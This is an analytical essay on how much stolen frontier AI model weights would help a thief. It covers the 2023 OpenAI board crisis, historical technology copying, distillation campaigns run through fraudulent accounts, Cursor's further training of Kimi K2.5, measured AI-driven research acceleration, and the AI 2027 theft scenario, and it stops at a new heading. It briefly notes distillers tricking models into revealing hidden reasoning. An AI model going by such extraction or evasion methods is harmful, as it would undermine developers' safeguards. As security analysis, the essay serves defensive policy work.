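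The moves in 2026 were mostly between American companies that already had large numbers of chips. They help explain why those companies stay close to one another, but they are weaker evidence of what a foreign state could gain. Aschenbrenner did worry that a Chinese developer could offer $100 million to someone who knew all the secrets. That would still be less than a third of the roughly $390 million estimated for GPT-4.5's final training run.

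### The OpenAI crisis of November 2023

In November 2023, the people who build OpenAI's models turned against the board that controlled the company. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November. By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors reinstated Altman and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Jones (2023), in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*, reported that the software company Salesforce was also trying to hire them.

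Microsoft said it would employ all the OpenAI staff who were threatening to leave, and within days OpenAI took Altman back, according to Piedmont Exedra's (2026) report on a later trial. Throughout the crisis, the board controlled the organisation that owned GPT-4's weights, along with its code and data, but this gave the directors little bargaining power once 97% of the staff were threatening to leave. Investors and customers were also pressing the directors, so the staff's threat was not the only reason they gave in.

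Microsoft was unusual in having both legal rights to OpenAI's technology and its own chips. During the crisis, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the podcast On With Kara Swisher (2023) that customers had no reason to worry even if OpenAI disappeared: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data." He said Microsoft's rights allowed it to "continue the innovation" and not just serve the existing product, which is the same distinction as the one between using a model and producing its successors.

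Nadella had good reason to reassure customers, but Microsoft's actions suggest it was less confident about the people than his reassurances implied. By the morning after the dismissal, it had set up a subsidiary that could hire Altman and any employees who followed, according to Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026). Taking over the employees' shares in OpenAI would have cost about $25 billion, an estimate that Gulf News attributes to one of OpenAI's founders and The American Bazaar attributes to Microsoft.

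Twenty-five billion dollars is nearly twice the $13 billion that Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and about $32 million per employee. The figure reflects the value of the shares staff would have given up, so it doesn't directly measure what they knew. Nadella testified in May 2026 that Microsoft also wanted to stop Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman from starting a competitor. But Microsoft would have had less reason to consider such a purchase if it had already had everything it needed to carry on.

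In the same testimony, GeekWire reported, Nadella described the partnership as "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development" and a "massive dependency" on OpenAI. Intellectual property (IP) here includes the methods and designs behind the models. Nadella added that Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, and had diverted scarce compute from its own researchers. Buying access to OpenAI's results therefore somewhat reduced Microsoft's own ability to produce them, though the company also tried to keep building its own expertise.

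The employees never moved, so nobody found out how quickly they could have rebuilt their work at Microsoft. Microsoft was probably the easiest place to try, since few other companies had both the necessary chips and rights to the existing technology. The employees' threat was credible because Microsoft had both and was ready to hire them. In a country without many AI chips, the same 747 people could not have trained a frontier model.

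Researchers still have this kind of influence. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that elite researchers were leading a revolt inside the frontier companies.

### Older attempts to copy a technology

Some expertise is tacit, meaning that people have learned it through practice and have not written it down, perhaps because they can't. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American bomb designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) and found that they relied on judgement that newcomers acquired by working alongside experienced colleagues. The two sociologists argued that if countries stopped designing nuclear weapons and trained no new generation of designers, some of this knowledge could disappear even if the documents survived.

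The early history of the bomb partly fits their argument. The United States took about three years to build and test its first bomb. The Soviet Union took four years after starting a crash programme in 1945, even though the physicist and spy Klaus Fuchs had given it detailed information about the American plutonium bomb. Britain took nearly six years after its decision in 1947, even though British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

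Tacit knowledge explains only part of these delays, because both countries also had to build reactors and plutonium plants. The Soviet Union also moved beyond copying, and in 1951 it tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of its own design. It could build on what it had copied because it had excellent physicists and, by then, the factories.

The Soviet Union had less success copying computers. In the late 1960s, it and its allies decided to base a common family of computers on IBM's System/360, which IBM had announced in 1964. Engineers had to make the design work with components their own factories could produce, and the first machines appeared only in the early 1970s, after IBM had announced the next generation, System/370, in 1970. The Soviet bloc later copied System/370 too, again years behind IBM.

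Weak component manufacturing would have held back Soviet computers whatever design the engineers had chosen. The copying gave users access to a large body of existing software, but it tied them to the decisions of a company whose next product they could not see and drew resources away from Soviet designs.

*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a February 2024 talk by Jeffrey Ladish, describes a more recent case in which China stole plans rather than a finished product. China took many of the designs for the American F-35 fighter and used them in building a similar aircraft. The United States had spent more than $50 billion on the F-35's intellectual property alone. China avoided some of that cost but still had to build an aircraft that flew.

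Someone with a copied weights file needs chips and inference code to run it, but doesn't need a factory or years of practice to get a model that works as well as the original. The closest equivalent in the System/360 case is the software, because Soviet-bloc programmers could adapt IBM's operating systems and run many existing programs.

The delays in these older cases therefore greatly overstate how long a thief would need to put a frontier model to use, but they are more relevant to producing the next model. Having IBM's software did not give the Soviet bloc the team planning System/370, just as having a model's weights does not give a thief the researchers working on its successor. A thief who wants to move beyond the copied model needs a capable team, as the Soviet bomb programme had, unless the model itself can do enough of the research.

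## Using one model to train another

A copied model can help produce its successor even if it does none of the research. Its holder can train it further, use it to teach a different model, or have it write and mark exercises for another model to learn from. Companies already do all of this with open-weight models, and Chinese developers have trained their own models on answers from closed American ones. These cases are the closest available evidence of how stolen weights would help a thief build its next model.

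### Three ways to use an old model

The simplest way to use one model to train another is to load a copy of its weights into training software and continue training on new data or tasks. The new model starts with everything the old one had learned, but normally has the same size and architecture.

Distillation transfers abilities from one model to another. A teacher model answers questions, and a student model learns to give similar answers. The student can be smaller and cheaper to run, or be designed to suit the holder's chips.

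A model can also write training problems, clean or translate existing data, or score another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a typical small project. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Many people call this distillation too.

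| Use | What the holder still needs | Possible with bought answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Training software, data or tasks, compute | No |
| Distillation | A student model, questions, compute | Yes, in a weaker form |
| Generating and grading data | A full training system for the other model | Yes, while the seller allows it |

### What the weights add to bought answers

At each step, a language model gives every token that could come next a probability. Suppose a teacher gives "rises" 60%, "grows" 30% and "falls" 10%. A customer sees one word, chosen at random with those odds. Someone running the weights sees all the probabilities and can train the student to match them by minimising

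*D* = Σ *p*ₜ(*v*) log [*p*ₜ(*v*) / *p*ₛ(*v*)],

where the sum runs over every possible token *v*, and *p*ₜ and *p*ₛ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give it. *D* is zero only when the two agree completely.

A student model that learns from bought answers can only raise its probability for the word it sees. Over a very large number of answers, its probabilities move towards the teacher's, but each answer contains much less information than the teacher's probabilities would. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by the researcher Nathan Lambert, says that the full method, in which the student learns from those probabilities directly, is impossible through the interfaces companies sell because they do not expose the necessary probabilities. The full method works most easily when teacher and student divide text into the same tokens,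 so a thief might have to design the student around the stolen model.

Someone with a model's weights can also use it as a teacher to assess a student model's own work token by token. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, describes a version of this technique in *Introducing Composer 2.5*, where the model served as its own teacher. When the model tried to call a tool that did not exist, Cursor inserted a hint listing the available tools and recalculated the model's token probabilities. It then trained the model to give those probabilities without the hint. Someone with a copy of a stronger model could use that as the teacher instead.

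Closed models usually hide most of their reasoning from customers, while someone running the weights can read all of it. Lambert's later note, *How distillation is used today*, argues that answers without the reasoning would be very hard to train on. Lambert thinks distillers do get some of the reasoning by tricking the model into revealing it. But *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a legal commentary by Sokhansanj (2026), found no evidence that they obtain complete hidden reasoning or token probabilities.

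A seller can also close suspected distillers' accounts or tamper with the answers they receive, as US agencies have recommended. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that many Chinese developers turned to Gemini after Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder. None of these defences works against someone running their own copy of the model, because the developer cannot see how they use it.

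One advantage of buying a model's answers is that the seller's chips produce them. Interconnects describes distillation through a paid service as a way for companies short of chips to get more compute. A Chinese developer with stolen weights would have to generate the same answers on its own scarce chips.

### DeepSeek's comparison of distillation and reinforcement learning

The classic experiment comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its first major reasoning model. DeepSeek used R1 to produce 800,000 training examples, then trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on them without any reinforcement learning. For comparison, it trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps.

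The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition), MATH-500 (a broader set of mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, own reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
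| Qwen 14B, distilled from R1 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from R1 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| R1 itself | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

Even the 14-billion-parameter distilled model beat the 32-billion-parameter model that learned by its own trial and error. But none of the distilled models matched R1, and the smallest fell far short. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going "beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

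R1's history supports that conclusion. DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to a much larger base model, without any worked examples of reasoning. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Once DeepSeek had paid to develop this ability, distillation could pass it on to other models at low cost.

A student model can score higher than its teacher usually does. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems on a single attempt, but 90.0% at least once in 64 attempts. Someone who has the model and can check its answers could keep only the correct solutions and train a student on them to solve the problems more reliably. According to Interconnects, Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from versions of Opus.

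### How much compute distillation saves

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broadly capable model several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The evidence, which Epoch AI calls patchy, includes Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers used other techniques besides distillation, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound. The evidence also includes GPT-5 mini, which is probably several times smaller than GPT-5. People comparing the two models' answers preferred GPT-5's only about 56% of the time, though small models tend to do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

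A saving of this size could explain much of how Kimi K2.5 roughly matched GPT-5 with one-eleventh of the training compute. At the usual rate of improvement in methods, the months between the two releases account for a factor of at most 1.7, which leaves a factor of about seven unexplained. Distillation might explain most of that, but so might better engineering at Moonshot or benchmarks that overstate its model's ability.

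It is unclear how much more a stolen frontier model would save, because the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Lambert writes that leading open projects have struggled to switch to the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected one often works best. For example, Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American start-up Thinking Machines pre-trained its own model, Inkling, but began fine-tuning it on data from Kimi K2.5, a model anyone can download. A stolen model is most likely to be worth the trouble as a teacher in a field where open models are weak. Lambert's example is a benchmark of research-level physics on which American companies are far ahead.

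### The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says the companies broke its terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China.

| Company | Exchanges | What it was after |
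|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading for reinforcement learning, answers to politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, programming, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and use of tools |

DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria. It also asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

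In June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. All these counts come from Anthropic, which supports tighter chip controls and competes with the companies it accuses.

Interconnects estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The dataset for the equivalent stage of Olmo 3 contained 20 billion. At $15 per million tokens, even 400 billion would cost $6 million, compared with the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research compute in a year. Getting access was probably a bigger obstacle than paying for it. DeepSeek's campaign was much smaller. It involved less than a fifth as many exchanges as the examples DeepSeek had generated with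 R1 to train its own student models.

### Whether distillation explains how China caught up

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the "critical core" of six Chinese companies' AI development. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, naming engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other causes.

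The agencies' public document lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than six months after R1 and about ten weeks after R1's revision, so distilling it cannot explain how R1 caught up with o1. The entry could refer to later versions of V3, and the agencies may have classified evidence that the document leaves out.

The agencies also claim that Moonshot used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect, because it came out only weeks before K3. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one case of illicit distillation from a model of the Fable or Mythos class by August. MiniMax's quick change of target shows that a company can start collecting data within a day, so Moonshot could have used some Fable 5 data in the last stages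 of training. K3 is much less likely to have got most of its ability from that data.

Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, makes the most detailed case that distillation's role is overstated. Beren works at Zyphra, a developer that also distils other companies' models, and argues as follows:

1. Developers use distilled examples mostly to give a model a first foothold on a kind of problem.
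2. The large gains then come from reinforcement learning, in which the model has to learn from its own attempts rather than another model's.
3. The hard parts of that stage, such as reliable graders and varied tasks, are things a company has to build for itself.
4. A company that lost access to American models could pay Chinese experts to write the first examples, as American developers pay experts through data companies.

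DeepSeek's results support the claim that a model can learn to reason without a teacher. DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model released before any company had published a reasoning model. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version. But a model of the same size trained on R1's outputs scored 55.5%, although it started from a newer base. Losing access to teachers might not stop Chinese developers, but it could make their progress slower and more expensive. Z.ai's delay to GLM-5.5 is consistent with this, since a source partly blamed it on better defences against distillation.

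Beren's second step is also less convincing when the distiller has the teacher's weights. Unlike a distiller who only buys answers, they can use the teacher to calculate probabilities for the student's own attempts, and so guide the student during the later stages too.

The size of a campaign is a poor predictor of the resulting model's quality. MiniMax had almost four times as many exchanges as Moonshot, but Moonshot has the best open-weight model. The timing is also evidence against distillation being the main cause of Chinese models' quality. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a study by an American think tank, puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's index at about 3 points in January 2025 and about 9 points that November. Over the same period, according to the US agencies, more Chinese companies were starting to distil American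 models. The gap might have grown more without distillation, and SCSP warns that benchmark scores cannot separate the effects of distillation from those of Chinese engineering.

On this evidence, distillation has probably helped capable developers work faster and spend less, but it is unlikely to be the main reason they are capable. The companies accused of the largest distillation campaigns already had their own chips, researchers and training systems.

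### Whether distillation is theft of a model

Sokhansanj argues that distillation is not theft, because a distiller sees only a model's answers to prompts, never its weights or source code. Copyright protects code, which distillation does not copy, and American law does not treat an AI system as an author. Trade secret law protects information that a company tries to keep secret, but anyone with an account can see ordinary answers. Breaking a company's terms of service does not make distillation theft either. Sokhansanj thinks the companies have a stronger legal case when distillers use false identities to get around a ban.

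The practice is also common. In court this year, Elon Musk acknowledged that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that AI companies generally distil one another's models. Reuters reported that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised the subject in July.

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that distillation undermines chip controls by giving Chinese companies abilities without the cost of developing them. It recommends escalating sanctions, but concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much ability a campaign transfers.

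Distillation produces a different model that imitates the teacher on the kinds of questions the distiller chose, and the distiller has to supply the student model and the chips to train it. Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model at once, including abilities nobody has thought to test.

### How Cursor built on Kimi K2.5

Cursor is the best-documented example of a company taking a near-frontier model's weights and training them much further. Moonshot confirmed, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), that Cursor built its model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5 under an authorised commercial partnership.

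*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes two main training stages. Cursor first continued Kimi's pre-training on a large dataset of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that closely resembled its customers' work. CursorBench, Cursor's private test, uses real requests from its own engineers. Figures in brackets are the other developers' own results.

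| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

The improvement on CursorBench is large, but Cursor trained the model for exactly this kind of work and with the same software. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public bug-fixing test, Composer 2 scored almost the same as Moonshot had reported for the original Kimi. The results suggest that Cursor brought the model close to the frontier in Cursor's own speciality, but they don't measure its performance in other fields.

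Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model to choose more reliably among solutions it could already find. If so, a copied model's existing abilities would limit how far its holder could improve it. Cursor measured both the average score and the chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed, and found that both rose throughout training. In this case, further training seems to have let the model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

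Cursor needed a large training system to do this. It ran each practice task in a separate virtual computer, and a single cluster could manage hundreds of thousands of these computers. Cursor also wrote its own low-level software for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips and ran a copy of its product's servers so the model could practise with the tools customers use. Another company, Fireworks AI, ran the inference for reinforcement learning.

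For Composer 2.5, released in May, Cursor started again from the same Kimi weights and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the new model ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. According to handyai's *Model Drop* (2026), Cursor's own training accounted for 85% of the model's total compute. If that total includes Moonshot's original training, Cursor used about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly six times as many as Moonshot and half the estimate for GPT-5. Starting from the Kimi weights would then have saved Cursor only 15% of the compute, although Cursor also avoided the experiments and data collection that Moonshot had needed to produce them.

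SpaceX bought Cursor, which stopped relying on Moonshot's weights once it could train a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model* reports that this model uses 10 to 20 times as much compute as Cursor's earlier ones. In July, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, trained alongside Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Kimi's weights had let Cursor compete before it could pre-train a frontier-sized model, but a company that wants a much larger model eventually has to train a new base.

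Few holders of a copied model could do as well as Cursor. It had already trained two earlier coding models, and it knew from its customers' work which tasks to train on. It could also pay Fireworks to run Kimi because Moonshot had published the weights and approved the arrangement. A thief with a closed American model could hardly hire a reputable company to run it, and would have to build that part of the training system without help.

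## When models do the research that produces their successors

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, it kept the weights but nearly lost the people who could produce the next model. If a model could do those people's work, anyone who stole its weights would also get much of the labour and some of the know-how needed to train a successor. Having the weights would then largely amount to having the capacity to train a successor, although the thief would still need other things, mainly chips.

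A research team made of models is also easier to copy than a human one. If someone steals a model's weights, the thief and the owner can both run thousands of copies of it at the same time, whereas a researcher like Noam Shazeer can't work for Google and OpenAI at once.

### How much research models already do

The developers themselves publish most of the figures. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects several from Anthropic, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds a measure of how long the company's agents work.

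| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: AI's share of approved code | Low single digits (January 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Anthropic: research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision | 1% (March 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| OpenAI: agent workdays per human workday in research | Below 1 (before June 2026) | 3.1 (mid-August 2026) |

OpenAI counts eight hours of running time as one agent workday. By August, the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users were using more than $7,000.

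People still direct the work. At OpenAI, very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

A copy made in late 2026 would therefore be closer to a large staff of programmers and assistants than to a complete research team. It would also lack the developer's code and records, although models can already reconstruct some research from the materials they are given. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a benchmark in which models try to reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved it fifteen months later.

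### From more code to faster progress

Writing code faster speeds up research only as far as the rest of the work allows. If coding took a share *s* of researchers' time and nothing else gets faster, the largest possible speed-up is

1 / (1 − *s*).

If *s* is one half, even instant coding could at most double the pace. Readers raised this objection to an analysis by Kwa, a researcher at the nonprofit evaluator METR, who had tried to infer how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers from how much code they produce.

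Asking staff how much AI helps them isn't reliable either. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, citing its sample size, its wording and people's difficulty in judging their own speed-up.

METR then looked for the effect in the models themselves. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the main calculation, which used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

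*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data give results between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought that other causes had mattered more in late 2025. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

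Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

Anthropic's own figures support this. In the public version of a report in August, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace of research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress that is twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company has already crossed that threshold.

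The speedup a thief might get from such a model can be roughly estimated from Anthropic's own. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase in Anthropic's pace from 1 to 1.9, the company would have progressed at about 1.18 times its old pace without that extra help, so AI makes its research about 1.6 times as fast. A thief with no comparable tools might gain that much. A Chinese developer with its own model a few months behind would gain less, because its agents already provide some of the same help.

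### A simple model of labour and experiments

Researchers need both labour, to think of ideas and write code, and experimental compute, to find out which ideas work. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two in a model of AI research. In its simplest version, research effort is

*F* = *K*^γ × *L*^(1−γ),

where *K* is experimental compute, *L* is labour and γ is the weight of compute. Research speed is proportional to *F*^λ. The exponent λ is at most 1, and a lower value means that extra effort brings less extra speed, for example because teams duplicate one another's work.

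With human researchers, a developer can have many people and few chips, or the reverse. When AI supplies the labour, *L* is the number of copies that the developer can run, which also depends on chips. Suppose that a thief and a leader have the same model and divide their chips between agents and experiments in the same way. The thief's speed relative to the leader's is then

(thief's compute / leader's compute)^λ.

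A thief with a fifth of the leader's compute and an exponent (λ) of 0.5 advances at √0.2, or about 45%, of the leader's speed. A fifth of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would be about a sixth of all the AI compute in China. The table varies both the thief's share of compute and λ. The values are illustrative because nobody has measured λ well.

| Thief's share of the leader's compute | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 |
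|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 81% | 71% | 62% | 50% |
| One fifth | 62% | 45% | 32% | 20% |
| One tenth | 50% | 32% | 20% | 10% |

The same model can be used to estimate how much the theft itself helps the thief. Suppose that the thief's own model did only a tenth as much research per chip as the stolen one, and that γ and λ are both 0.5. Before the theft, the thief would advance at 25% of the leader's speed. Copying the better model would raise this to 45%, closing just over a quarter of the gap. Matching the leader's chips as well would close the rest.

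At 45% of the leader's speed, the thief falls behind by a little over half a month every month. Six months after the theft, it would be about 3.3 months behind, roughly where the best open-weight model already is. But the formula leaves out what followers learn from the leaders' work. Moonshot and other followers have much less compute than the leaders, yet their lag has not kept growing. A thief could also learn from the leader's work, unless the leader stopped releasing its best models.

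The formula also assumes that the thief knows the leader's training methods. Stolen weights provide models that can do research, but those models may have to rediscover how they were trained. A thief who has also obtained the methods can start improving on them at once.

### Whether labour can replace compute

The value of the copied workers depends on how well they can make up for experiments the developer can't run. More labour might help a developer choose better experiments and learn more from small ones. But if a new method has to be tested in a large, expensive run, extra researchers can do little until chips are available.

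Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this from how much labour and compute companies had bought. They estimated headcounts, wages, compute and chip prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 yearly observations. They used these to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, companies use σ% more compute per employee. The two inputs replace each other fairly easily when σ is above 1, but each is of limited use without the other when σ is below 1.

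They obtained opposite answers from two versions of the model:

- **Compute measured in chips.** The estimate was 2.58, so labour could readily replace compute.
- **Compute measured in large experiments.** Testing ideas near the frontier gets more expensive as frontier models grow. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, the estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Labour could then hardly replace compute at all.

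The next table shows how much the answer changes the effect of ten times as much labour with no extra experimental compute. It assumes that the two inputs start with equal weight and that λ is 0.5.

| σ | Research effort | Research speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 2.1 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

If the first estimate is right, a developer that stole a much better model could double its research speed without adding chips. If the second is right, a developer whose researchers are already waiting for compute would speed up its research very little by stealing the model, though it could still use the model for other work.

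Neither estimate is strong enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no data on most companies' research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, the ratio that one news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the assumption could badly distort the second estimate. Denain and Wu's later figures, which use somewhat different categories, suggest that the ratio varies a lot between companies. The first estimate dropped to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when Whitfill and Wu calculated chip prices differently.

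Later research has not resolved the disagreement. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed, because very small experiments can already predict some results at larger scales, but perhaps not the ones that matter most. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats human labour, experimental compute, inference compute and training compute as separate possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experimental compute out of its model, so it can't show when a shortage of that compute would stop progress.

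Some methods help only in large models, which makes them harder to discover with few chips. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a design improves efficiency by 1.1 times in a small training run and by 4 times in a run 100,000 times as large. Davidson thinks this would only slightly slow automated research at leading companies. It would probably hurt a thief more, because the thief could do fewer large runs to find such methods and would benefit less from them in its smaller models.

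This year's events at the companies are some evidence against the most pessimistic estimate. If experiments had limited all progress, AI labour could not have produced most of Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments in August than at any time since the company's records began in January 2025. But OpenAI's compute had also grown significantly, and the company expects compute to become a more important limit as AI removes other limits.

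### The theft in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known scenario in which a state steals an automated research team. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, and measures research automation with a multiplier. At a multiplier of 3, a company makes as much progress in methods in one week as it would in three weeks without AI.

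In the scenario AI 2027, the Chinese company DeepCent is about six months behind its American rival OpenBrain in mid-2026. Chinese leaders want to steal OpenBrain's weights but expect to succeed only once, so they wait for a better model instead of taking the current one. By January 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples its pace of research, and China steals the model's weights in February.

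By August DeepCent has deployed the stolen model, trained it further and reduced its lag to two months. Its research multiplier is 10, but OpenBrain has built Agent-3 in the same months and has a multiplier of 25. DeepCent is moving at half OpenBrain's pace, "mainly due to the compute deficit". China has 10% of the world's AI compute, nearly all of it used by DeepCent, while OpenBrain alone has 20%. After American security improves further, DeepCent has to train its own models again.

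Copying the team isn't enough, because its experiments take more compute than running the team does. In June, OpenBrain runs 250,000 copies of Agent-3 on 6% of its compute but uses 25% for experiments. Similarly, Russia's spies in the story regularly steal American methods, but these are of little use to a country without a major AI project of its own.

Under the simple model, compute alone would not explain the whole gap. With half of OpenBrain's chips and an exponent of 0.5, DeepCent would move at 71% of OpenBrain's speed. The exponent would have to be 1 for DeepCent to move at half the speed. OpenBrain's newer model probably accounts for part of the gap, even though the scenario attributes most of it to chips.

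The scenario doesn't isolate the value of the weights, because China also has spies who keep reporting OpenBrain's methods. In the scenario, the Chinese government also merges the country's AI research, whereas China's chips in 2026 were divided among competing companies. A real thief might therefore have much less compute than DeepCent.

In July 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues pushed back their median forecast for a superhuman coder by a year and a half, but still considered 2027 a serious possibility. In November they explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year when they published the scenario, and that their medians had been somewhat later. In December they corrected a graph and noted that the median of one of them, Eli Lifland, had been 2030 at publication.

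Research at Anthropic nevertheless appears to be slightly ahead of the original story. The scenario assumes that about half of AI progress comes from better methods and the other half from more compute. Doubling overall progress would therefore require methods to improve about 3 times as fast, a multiplier OpenBrain reaches in January 2027. METR's estimate that progress would nearly double was for October 2026, three months earlier. If AI accounted for only 80% of the acceleration, the equivalent multiplier would be about 2.4. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also puts the real world several months ahead of the scenario. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

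### Greenblatt's case for protecting weights first

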